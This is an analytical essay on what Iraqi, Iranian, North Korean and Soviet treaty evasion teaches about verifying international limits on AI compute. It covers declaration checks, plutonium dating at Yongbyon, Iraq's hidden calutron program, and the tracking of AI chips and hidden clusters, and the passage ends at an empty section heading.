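# Lessons from Iraqi, Iranian, North Korean and Soviet treaty evasion for compute verification

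## What verification must establish and what a compute agreement would check

In arms control, verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Most of the practice comes from nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts more than fifty years of it, under more than a dozen agreements. But Iraq, Iran, North Korea and the Soviet Union each did weapons-related work that a treaty forbade or required them to report, and each hid some of it from inspectors or treaty partners for years.

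Researchers now apply these cases to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Specialised processors called AI chips supply most of it, and most of those chips are in data centers. Several groups have drafted international agreements that would limit how much compute anyone may use for an AI system. If a government signed one and then tried to cheat, it and the people trying to catch it would face much the same problems as Iraq and its inspectors did in the 1980s.

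### Correct and complete

Agreements that provide for inspections usually begin with a declaration, a state's formal list of the sites, materials or equipment that the agreement covers. Inspectors must then check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the listed things are there in the stated amounts and for the stated use, and whether it is complete, meaning that nothing is missing from the list.

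Suppose a state declares three data centers with 40,000 AI chips between them. Inspectors visit all three, count 40,000 chips and match the serial numbers. They have confirmed that the declaration is correct, but they still know almost nothing about whether a fourth data center exists.

Inspectors can finish checking whether a declaration is correct, because it lists a limited number of sites and the host must give them access. Checking whether it is complete has no clear end point, because an undeclared site (a facility that the state had to report and did not) could be anywhere in the country. Finding one such site disproves completeness, but no number of innocent buildings can prove it. If inspectors find nothing, they can report only where they looked, what methods they used, and that they found no undeclared sites there.

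Production and shipment totals can partly solve this problem. If outsiders know how many chips the factories made and where the sellers shipped them, they can subtract the declared chips and see whether any are missing, even without knowing where the missing ones are. The reliability of this check depends on how accurate the totals are.

### The treaties that the four states evaded

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and commits every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. Those other members accept safeguards, which are accounting, inspection and surveillance measures run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to show that their civilian nuclear industry stays civilian. Under a safeguards agreement, as Baker describes it, a state declares all the nuclear material on its territory. Inspectors then measure the material, compare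 each plant's layout with its design and monitor the plant. These checks test whether the declaration is correct, and they aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, about what a first bomb might need. To find undeclared sites, the agency relied on its own limited information and on tips that national intelligence services chose to share, and the older form of safeguards repeatedly missed such sites. After Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that widens the agency's access to information and places.

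The United States and the Soviet Union relied on remote monitoring rather than inspectors to verify their 1972 agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two missile defense sites (one after 1974), with at most 100 interceptors at each, and restricted where each could build large early-warning radars. An interim agreement signed the same day froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Its 1979 successor, SALT II, which the US Senate never ratified, also had no provision for inspectors. Under all three, each side used national technical means, which are the satellites, radar, signal interception and other remote monitoring that a state runs for itself. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it by deliberate concealment, and a joint commission heard complaints. Remote monitoring suited these agreements because missile silos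 and early-warning radars are large and stand outdoors. Later US-Soviet treaties added detailed declarations and on-site inspection.

The Biological Weapons Convention has neither inspectors nor anything that satellites could usefully count. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, counts 189 states parties. Article I of the 1972 treaty text commits them "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether a fermenter full of bacteria is legal can therefore depend on what its owner means to do with the bacteria. Dando and Whitby (2025) recount how talks on a verification protocol failed in 2001, when the American ambassador Donald Mahley rejected the draft. His stated reason was that the traditional approach to verification, which had worked for many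 other weapons, "is not a workable structure for biological weapons". The question of verification is still open. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a working group whose remit includes compliance and verification had five negotiating days left after its August session, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

| State | Treaty | What it hid | Years |
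|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | NPT; after the 1991 Gulf War, also the UN's disarmament terms | Uranium enrichment and bomb design; a biological weapons program | Nuclear work from the early 1980s to 1991; biological program until 1995 |
| Iran | NPT | Uranium enrichment, including the plants at Natanz and Fordow | Mid-1980s to 2002–03; Fordow until 2009 |
| North Korea | NPT, until it announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Plutonium missing from its first declaration; later, uranium enrichment | Plutonium until 1992; enrichment from about the late 1990s to 2010 |
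| Soviet Union | Biological Weapons Convention; ABM Treaty | A biological weapons program, much of it inside the civilian organisation Biopreparat; the purpose of a large radar near Krasnoyarsk | Biological program from the early 1970s to 1992; radar found in 1983, violation admitted in 1989 |

Ordinary safeguards inspections of declared sites uncovered only one item in the table, North Korea's plutonium. Most of the rest came to light through a lost war, defectors, opposition groups, satellites and foreign intelligence.

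### What a compute agreement would limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which the rules apply. Thresholds are usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The four proposals would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and three would also license or monitor training at lower levels.

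The thousandfold range in proposed thresholds is easier to picture as a number of chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that. At that rate, 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed threshold, in about a month. Reaching 10^27, the loosest, would take 100,000 of them more than nine months. A verifier would therefore have to watch for a large computer room under the strictest proposal and something closer to an industrial plant under the loosest. Much of the disagreement over whether compute verification is feasible arises because people have different thresholds in mind.

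The worry is about what AI models can do, but a compute agreement would limit chips, mostly because chips can be counted. They are physical objects that have to be made, shipped and installed, unlike code and ideas, which can be emailed across a border. Very few firms can make the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks: the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory. Nuclear safeguards similarly rely on the fact that the material needed for a bomb is hard to make.

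Rules aimed at research are harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers reviewing AI training for forbidden methods and training data for forbidden improvements. It might be hard even to define a forbidden data improvement. The reviews of training cover only chips that are already monitored, so they cannot rule out work in a small secret data center. Verifying a research ban therefore also depends on knowing where the chips are.

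Chips are an imperfect control point too, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A threshold that covers the dangerous systems this year may miss them later, and if it is lowered, inspectors have to look for ever smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten also analyze only specialized AI chips. They exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors but don't claim that those are harmless.

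### The three jobs of compute verification

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips big enough to break the agreement must be under control. They derive three jobs for verification from this.

**Keeping monitored chips within the rules.** Verifiers must establish what the chips in known facilities are computing. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the site, instruments would measure power draw and network traffic, and verifiers could rerun a sample of declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. Some of this technology is unfinished, but the two researchers expect this job to be solvable because verifiers have the crude fallback of having the chips switched off and checking that they stay off. A lower threshold makes the job more expensive but not fundamentally different.

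Verifiers would follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. As a fallback, governments could halt production, because so few plants exist. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

**Finding hidden chips.** Under an agreement, states would begin by declaring most of the millions of AI chips that already exist, which would bring those chips under monitoring. Verification would also have to find covert compute, meaning AI chips that a state holds or uses outside the agreement's declarations and monitoring. The available figures are consistent with a large amount of it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centers it had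 identified housed only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of the remainder and leave something like a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. If a thousand chips are enough for a violation, a hidden cluster could be far below that ceiling and still break the agreement.

They judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They acknowledge that this threshold comes from one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only when nobody is trying to hide the building. They do not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

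The verification tasks depend on one another. If chip tracking works from the day an agreement starts, no new chips reach hidden facilities, and the search for covert compute only has to cover chips that already existed. If tracking misses new chips, they can keep reaching hidden facilities, and the search never finishes.

In the older vocabulary, monitoring known chips concerns correctness, while tracking new chips and finding hidden ones concern completeness. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals give more attention to monitoring known chips than to the other two tasks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is typical in that it proposes a way to collect raw evidence of what a known cluster has been doing and leaves the prevention of undeclared compute out of scope. That scope is reasonable for a single paper, but a whole field with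 the same focus begins to resemble IAEA safeguards before 1991, which were good at checking only the sites that states had chosen to declare.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty limiting compute is in force, and the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, are not known to be negotiating one. In September they agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The dialogue was to cover sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions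 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Their next meeting is due in mid-December.

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips through unilateral export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats enforcement of those controls as a chance to test methods, such as video inspection of data centers and short-notice requests to return a chip, before an international agreement needs them. Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe several approaches and conclude that they vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

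### Two limits of the comparison

Baker finds that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, but undetected failures would not appear in the record. Ten exposed programs could mean that ten states cheated and verifiers caught them all, or that twenty cheated and half were never found. The detection rate therefore cannot be calculated from the known cases, which probably also overrepresent states that hid their violations poorly.

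The historical record also has little trace of states that considered cheating but gave up the idea because they expected to be caught, although these are verification's best results. The two omissions bias the record in opposite directions, by unknown amounts. Cases exposed by accident, through a war or a defector, are more informative than most because they show what a verification system was missing while it was running. Iraq's nuclear program and Biopreparat are both examples.

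The other limit concerns who is checking whom. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) criticize AI researchers for confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA safeguards check within a state that a civilian nuclear program is civilian. Arms control verification takes place between states that have agreed to limit their weapons, and depending on the protocol they negotiate, it can be very intrusive or entirely remote. Three of the four states here (Iraq, Iran and North Korea) were evading checks of the IAEA kind, mostly as weaker countries under pressure from stronger ones, and only the Soviet Union was a rival of equal power.

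An agreement between the United States and China would need both kinds at once. Private companies own many of the chips, so each government would have to police its own industry, roughly as the IAEA polices a power reactor. Each would then have to check that the other was really doing so. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze that second step, and Panda and McKeon expect its main obstacles to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons.

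## Checking a first declaration, as in North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and owed the IAEA a safeguards agreement within 18 months. The agreement entered into force in April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). By then the country had spent six years running a reactor well suited to making plutonium, with no inspectors present. When North Korea submitted its first declaration on May 4, 1992, the IAEA had to check both what the country possessed and what it had made since 1986. A compute agreement would start with the same problem, because companies have already sold millions of AI chips without keeping records for a verifier.

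### A hundred grams of plutonium

North Korea declared seven sites at Yongbyon and elsewhere. They included the working reactor, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, two much larger reactors under construction, and a "Radiochemical Laboratory". The laboratory was an unfinished plant, 180 meters long and six stories high, for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel.

North Korea also declared about 100 grams of plutonium. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), the country reported that damaged fuel rods had contained about 130 grams and that operators had recovered about 90 grams in spring 1990, in a single campaign (one run of the plant). The campaign would have used about 70 of the reactor's roughly 8,000 rods. The recovered amount was about a ninetieth of the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as a significant quantity.

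### How the IAEA dated the plutonium

Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste from separating it. They also swiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria and partner laboratories in Europe and the United States analyzed the samples in two ways.

One analysis measured when the plant had separated the plutonium. It works like this:

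1. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241. *Seaborg's Plutonium?* (2014) gives the half-life as 14.4 years.
2. Separation strips out the americium along with everything else that is not plutonium, which sets the clock to zero.
3. Americium then builds up again at a known rate. After *t* years, the number of americium-241 atoms per remaining plutonium-241 atom is about R = e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 / 14.4, or 0.048 per year. (Americium-241 decays too, but so slowly that it makes no difference over a few years.)
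4. The laboratory measures R and solves for the age: t = ln(1 + R) / λ.

For a swipe analyzed in mid-1992, R would be about 0.05 if the plant had separated the plutonium one year earlier, 0.10 for two years and 0.16 for three. Those values are far enough apart to distinguish one year's work from the next. The method also works over much longer periods. *Improved Plutonium and Americium Photon Branching Ratios from Microcalorimeter Gamma Spectroscopy* (2020) compared calculated ages with the documented separation dates of two reference materials from 1970, and the calculations were off by 22 and 184 days.

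If North Korea had run a single campaign in 1990, all the plutonium in the glove boxes should have dated from that year, but the IAEA's results pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The 1989 date might have had an innocent explanation, because americium left behind by a sloppy separation can make plutonium look older than it is. The 1991 date was harder to explain, since leftover americium cannot make plutonium look younger, but purifying older plutonium again that year would have produced the same date. The dates alone therefore did not prove that North Korea had processed more fuel than it had declared.

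The other analysis addressed that question by comparing plutonium isotopes. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239. The longer the fuel stays in, the more of this plutonium absorbs further neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and then plutonium-241. Isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical processing, so a batch of plutonium and the traces it leaves in its waste should have the same isotope ratios. But the share of plutonium-240 in North Korea's waste and glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium it had given inspectors.

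Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the UN Security Council that the IAEA (1993) published. The mismatch meant there had to be other plutonium that matched the waste and other waste that matched the plutonium. The IAEA also calculated that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium.

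North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the reactor had irradiated its fuel unevenly. It provided few operating records to support this. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove-box measurements.

The IAEA still could not tell whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing, because the isotope ratio in a waste sample does not depend on how much waste there is. If the extra fuel came from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, at most a few tens of grams would be missing. The 5-megawatt reactor could have supplied much more. It had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough by Albright's estimate to unload 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel. At about 0.28 kilograms of plutonium per tonne, that fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kilograms,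 roughly one to two significant quantities.

### The two waste sites and the special inspection

Finding the missing waste might have settled how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic meters of waste. Ten kilograms would leave 2,000 cubic meters, enough to fill most of an Olympic swimming pool.

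In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building about 150 meters from the Radiochemical Laboratory and saw a single story with some military equipment in it. The United States then gave the agency satellite photographs taken during construction, which showed two stories and a pair of trenches leading from the laboratory. Earth piled around the lower story had since turned it into a basement, which the officials could not detect from inside the building. Other photographs showed an open-air site laid out like the waste stores next to Soviet-supplied research reactors, including one near Baghdad that the IAEA knew well. Later photographs showed the same site covered with soil and newly planted trees.

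Blix asked informally to visit both places and take samples. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and objected to the agency's reliance on information from a third party. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the agency's answer that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it had learned about the sites. The samples gave the agency a much stronger case for access than an American tip alone would have.

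On February 9, 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection. The safeguards agreement allowed one whenever a state's information was "not adequate" for the agency to do its job, but the agency had never requested one at an undeclared site. Its Board of Governors, which represents the member states, looked at the satellite pictures in closed session and endorsed the request without a vote. On March 12 North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT. On April 1 the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council, which only invited North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors out of the two sites.

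Inspectors could also have used the reactor core to reconstruct the past. The fuel rods had been in the reactor since 1986 if this was the original core, as North Korea maintained, but only since 1989 if North Korea had replaced the core that year. The IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions, because irradiation varies greatly between the center and the edge of the core. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the core without the measures the agency had asked for. It finished most of the work in under a month, using a machine that Western intelligence had not known about. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, in the storage pond, but they declined because nobody would know where in the core each rod had been.

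It is still uncertain whether North Korea unloaded the core in 1989. In *Reconstructing North Korea’s Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025) used simulations to test whether reprocessing waste could settle the question. They modeled a tank containing mixed waste from either five or six reactor cores and compared the two histories using eight isotope ratios. Their method favored the correct history in both cases. When they started from false irradiation figures, the results bunched at the edge of the assumed range closest to the true value, which would alert inspectors to a false declaration. The two histories imply similar totals, about 79 and 83 kilograms of plutonium by 2018. No one has tested the method on real North Korean waste, and inspectors would need access to the tank.

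### Enrichment outside the freeze

The United States and North Korea ended the immediate crisis with the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor, the Radiochemical Laboratory, a fuel fabrication plant and the two unfinished reactors, in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to weapons work. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. The full check of the 1992 declaration had to wait until the new power reactors were well advanced, and it never took place. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the key issues.

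The five frozen facilities all belonged to the plutonium route to a bomb. The other route, enriching uranium, requires neither a reactor nor a separation plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235. While inspectors watched the frozen plants, North Korea worked on enrichment with help from the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's supply network. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged the program. The oil deliveries stopped, and in December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and ordered the inspectors to leave. They later returned, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009.

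In November 2010 North Korea showed a newly built centrifuge hall at Yongbyon to visiting American experts, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The North Koreans told them the plant was running. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons* notes that nobody had independently confirmed this, and that US officials thought North Korea probably had other, hidden enrichment plants.

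The IAEA now follows the program from outside North Korea. In August 2025 it reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Construction had started in December 2024 and the exterior was complete by May 2025, according to Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) had found support for the agency's view in commercial satellite images.

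A year later the agency knew much more, largely because North Korean state media had published photographs from inside. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) and Egypt Independent report that the photographs showed centrifuges on two floors, and that the agency estimated the building could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. There were also signs that an annex at Kangson had started operating in January 2026. In November the agency's current head, Rafael Grossi, reported that North Korea had also extended its original Yongbyon enrichment plant. The work began in mid-September and the exterior was complete by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). So the agency can spot a new wing within weeks at a complex it already watches. But it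 has depended heavily on what North Korea chose to show to learn about the inside of these plants, and it cannot measure how much uranium they have enriched.

### How to test a first declaration of AI chips

The material North Korea gave IAEA inspectors contained isotopic evidence against its declaration. A declared AI chip is much less informative. A verifier can use its serial number to trace it to the factory and the first buyer, but running a model leaves few lasting traces in the chip, and nothing in it shows whether the owner has other chips elsewhere. Verifiers would therefore have to rely on sales records to check a declaration.

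The IAEA's comparison worked because plutonium and its waste come from the same fuel. For chips, verifiers can compare independent records of the same shipment, starting with the maker's deliveries and the owner's declaration. They can also check the maker's figures against deliveries from the three producers of high-bandwidth memory. Each chip model uses a fixed number of memory units, so those deliveries limit how many chips the maker could have built. A country that imports its chips cannot alter the seller's records, whereas North Korea controlled all the operating records at Yongbyon. Verifiers lose this advantage when a country makes its own chips.

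The worldwide balance in Koopmanschap and Barten gives an idea of how good such records are now. It uses Epoch AI's data, and every new shipment changes the totals.

| | AI chips | Share of production |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Remainder attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Remainder attributed to other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |

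The remainder is about 4.5 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to stay unaccounted for, which would be 5% of production. Most of those chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked up. Tracing a chip identifies its owner but not necessarily its location.

An error of 5% would be respectable in many kinds of statistics, but its effect on an agreement depends on how much computing the missing chips could do. If each missing chip is one H100-equivalent running at 40% of its peak speed, it would perform about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year.

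| Compute threshold | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in a year | Share of all chips produced | Clusters of that size in a million missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.0004% | 12,600 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 0.004% | 1,260 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 0.4% | 13 |

At Yongbyon the uncertainty amounted to about one or two bombs' worth of plutonium. With chips, the uncertainty is enough for about 13 violations a year even under the loosest proposed threshold, and for thousands under the strictest. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would require monitoring any cluster above 16 H100s, and a million chips would make 62,500 clusters of that size.

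These figures come from outside researchers using mostly public information. Under an agreement, makers could disclose their records, which should shrink the error considerably. Verifiers could then test a country's declaration by sampling. They would need to draw serial numbers from the seller's shipment records rather than the declaration, so that a hidden chip is as likely to be picked as a declared one. If makers shipped a million chips to a country and it hid 5% of them, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one hidden chip. If it hid only 1,000, the sample would have to be about 3,000 for the same chance, which still seems manageable.

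Chips lost for innocent reasons are the bigger difficulty. Chips fail, and owners scrap them or resell them without telling the maker. If 2% of the million had dropped out of the records this way, 20,000 chips would be missing, and verifiers would struggle to notice another 1,000. Running 20,000 chips for about two weeks would be enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. An agreement could reduce the problem by making owners report resales and keep failed chips for counting, but it could not fix old records, which is a good reason to start early. Baker recommends building a limited verification system before governments need a strong one, and a register of chip sales would be a sensible first part.

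Verifiers should record serial numbers and locations before chips move into monitored data centers. Otherwise they could lose evidence about past use, much as the IAEA did when North Korea emptied its reactor. They also need to watch hardware outside the balance, such as consumer graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these cards to become more useful for AI as hardware improves and training methods need less communication between chips. A perfect count of AI chips could miss them, just as the freeze on plutonium plants missed enrichment.

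The lesson from North Korea applies partly to chips. Comparing independent accounts can expose a false declaration, and the declaring state does not control the most important records of imported chips. But where the records are wrong, verifiers would have little physical evidence to use instead, and the current error of about a million chips is too large for any of the proposed thresholds.

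## Finding undeclared sites, as in Iraq before 1991

North Korea gave inspectors material that contradicted its declaration. Inspectors in Iraq in the 1980s found no such contradiction, because the declared reactor fuel was where it should have been and nearly all the weapons work took place in buildings that the IAEA did not visit.

### Inside the fence at Tuwaitha

Iraq's declared nuclear research center was at Tuwaitha, just outside Baghdad. IAEA inspectors checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility there twice a year. Thorne (1992) had belonged to the Action Team, which the IAEA set up in April 1991 to inspect Iraq after the Gulf War, and estimates in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was enriching uranium elsewhere on the site, in Building 80, by spring 1988.

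Davis and Kay, who both took part in the 1991 inspections, defend the IAEA in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* against the charge that it should have noticed the program. They point out that safeguards covered declared nuclear material, not whole facilities. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and they found no record of any government giving it a reason to request one in Iraq.

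Iraq also cheated on a small scale in the part of its nuclear program that inspectors did see. It loaded one reactor with a fuel bundle meant only for display and secretly extracted about 3 grams of plutonium from it. It got another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards. Six grams is far too little for a bomb, but nobody discovered the extraction until after the Gulf War.

### Why Iraq built calutrons

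In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha that could have produced plutonium. Iraq then turned mainly to enriching uranium, and chose electromagnetic isotope separation. The United States had used this method, in machines called calutrons, to produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them into a beam and bends the beam with a magnet. An ion of mass m and charge q, accelerated through a voltage V into a magnetic field B, follows a circle of radius r = √(2mV/q) / B, so heavier ions make slightly wider circles. *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer and Hurni, 1995) shows that after half a turn two isotopes whose masses differ by Δm are about r × Δm/m apart. In Iraq's larger machines, where the beam's radius was 120 centimeters, this separated uranium-235 from uranium-238 by 120 × 3/238, or about 1.5 centimeters.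 Two pockets placed side by side catch the separate beams.

The method is simple but very slow, because natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235. Working as designed, one of Iraq's large separators would have collected about 2 kilograms of uranium a month, of which only 14 grams would have been uranium-235. Iraq planned to install 70 of these at a plant in Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to enrich uranium to 18%, and 20 smaller ones to take it to 93%. The plant would have made about 13 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year.

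The United States stopped using calutrons to enrich uranium once gaseous diffusion worked, and published most of the technical details between 1949 and the mid-1950s. According to Albright (1997), *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Iraq reviewed the method in 1981 and saw several advantages. The physics was in the open literature, the machines had no fast-moving parts, and one could break down without stopping the others. Export control lists did not cover the main equipment. Calutrons also needed a lot of labor, money and uranium, but Iraq accepted those demands, and it had spare hydroelectric power.

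American analysts had ruled calutrons out because they were slow and inefficient, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). They were looking for centrifuges. Davis and Kay consider this a major error, which the IAEA and independent experts also made. Export officials also had little reason for suspicion, since laboratories everywhere use vacuum pumps and power supplies. A European foundry cast the iron magnet cores in rough form for Iraq's state electricity company, and Iraq machined them to final shape at home.

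Gsponer and Hurni doubt that the program surprised Western governments. In 1979, while working in particle physics, Gsponer learned that Iraq was interested in an industrial plant of this kind, and he tried to warn arms control experts, with limited success. This is weak evidence that governments knew about Tarmiya, which Iraq did not begin building until 1987, but it suggests that a clue to the method existed more than a decade before the inspections.

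### How large the program was, and how close to a bomb

Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq spent $5–10 billion on its nuclear program between 1981 and 1991 and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* puts the calutrons alone at up to $8 billion. Albright, who had more of the Iraqi documents, says only that Iraq spent "more than $1 billion" on at least five enrichment methods. Inspectors seized a document that budgeted about $165 million for Tarmiya's buildings and power supply. The early estimates may well have been too high, but even the lowest is a lot of money for a program that outsiders had missed.

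Iraq's calutrons had produced little by the time war began in January 1991. Only eight of Tarmiya's 70 large separators were running, and in their best month they worked at about 5% of their design output. Drawing on Action Team reports and Iraqi records, Albright puts the whole calutron program's output at about 1,300 grams of low-enriched uranium, containing roughly 70 grams of uranium-235, or 0.3% of the IAEA's significant quantity. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Albright thinks Iraq could have reached that point in 1992 at the earliest, if it had used partly enriched uranium as feed, but more likely a year or two later. Iraq had wanted a second plant in case someone found and destroyed Tarmiya, but the copy at Ash Sharqat, in northern Iraq, still had no separators.

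Iraq's quickest route to a bomb was to use material that inspectors already knew about. In August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash program to turn its safeguarded, highly enriched reactor fuel into a weapon within six months. The IAEA inspected only twice a year, so it might have noticed the diversion too late. The program was months behind schedule when Gulf War bombing stopped it. Action Team inspectors concluded that Iraq could have completed a bomb design by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved certain technical problems, though a warhead small enough for its missiles would have taken much longer.

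### How the clues fitted together in 1991

During the war, American planners thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. A plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, which convinced the planners that the site was important. Large air raids destroyed it and the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat, though the planners did not yet know what either site was for.

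The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare all its work on weapons of mass destruction and gave inspectors access to any site, at least on paper. Iraq's two declarations in April left out the enrichment program. When the first inspection team arrived in May, it found the suspect buildings at Tuwaitha stripped and partly bulldozed. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the equipment was gone but much of the electrical supply remained. A 175-megawatt substation served the site, and about 130 one-megawatt transformers fed a single hall, which is more power than any transformer factory needs. The team took photographs but had no firm explanation.

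During the visit, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and described working on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Experts who had worked on the American calutrons then studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya and came to understand the project much better. Aerial or satellite photographs taken just after the team left showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The engineer's account helped analysts recognize these as probable calutron magnets.

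The second team therefore went looking for the discs. On June 23 Iraqi guards kept it out of a military compound where it had photographed crates through the fence, and three days later the compound was empty. On June 28 the team arrived without warning at another compound, near Fallujah. Guards again refused entry but let inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed the magnets on the trucks. Someone shot at them, but they kept the film.

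Faced with this evidence and the threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq declared its enrichment programs on July 7. It also admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, but still denied designing a bomb. In September, inspectors acting on another tip found the weapons program's records in Baghdad, and on October 14 Iraq acknowledged researching nuclear weapons.

Some accounts begin with an earlier clue. Iraq had held foreigners as human shields at Tuwaitha and other sites. After their release in December 1990, American laboratories reportedly found particles of enriched uranium on their clothes. Neither Thorne nor Davis and Kay mention this in their 1992 accounts. If true, the finding may have helped intelligence analysts, but the inspectors describe a chain of clues that does not depend on it.

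### What the Additional Protocol changed

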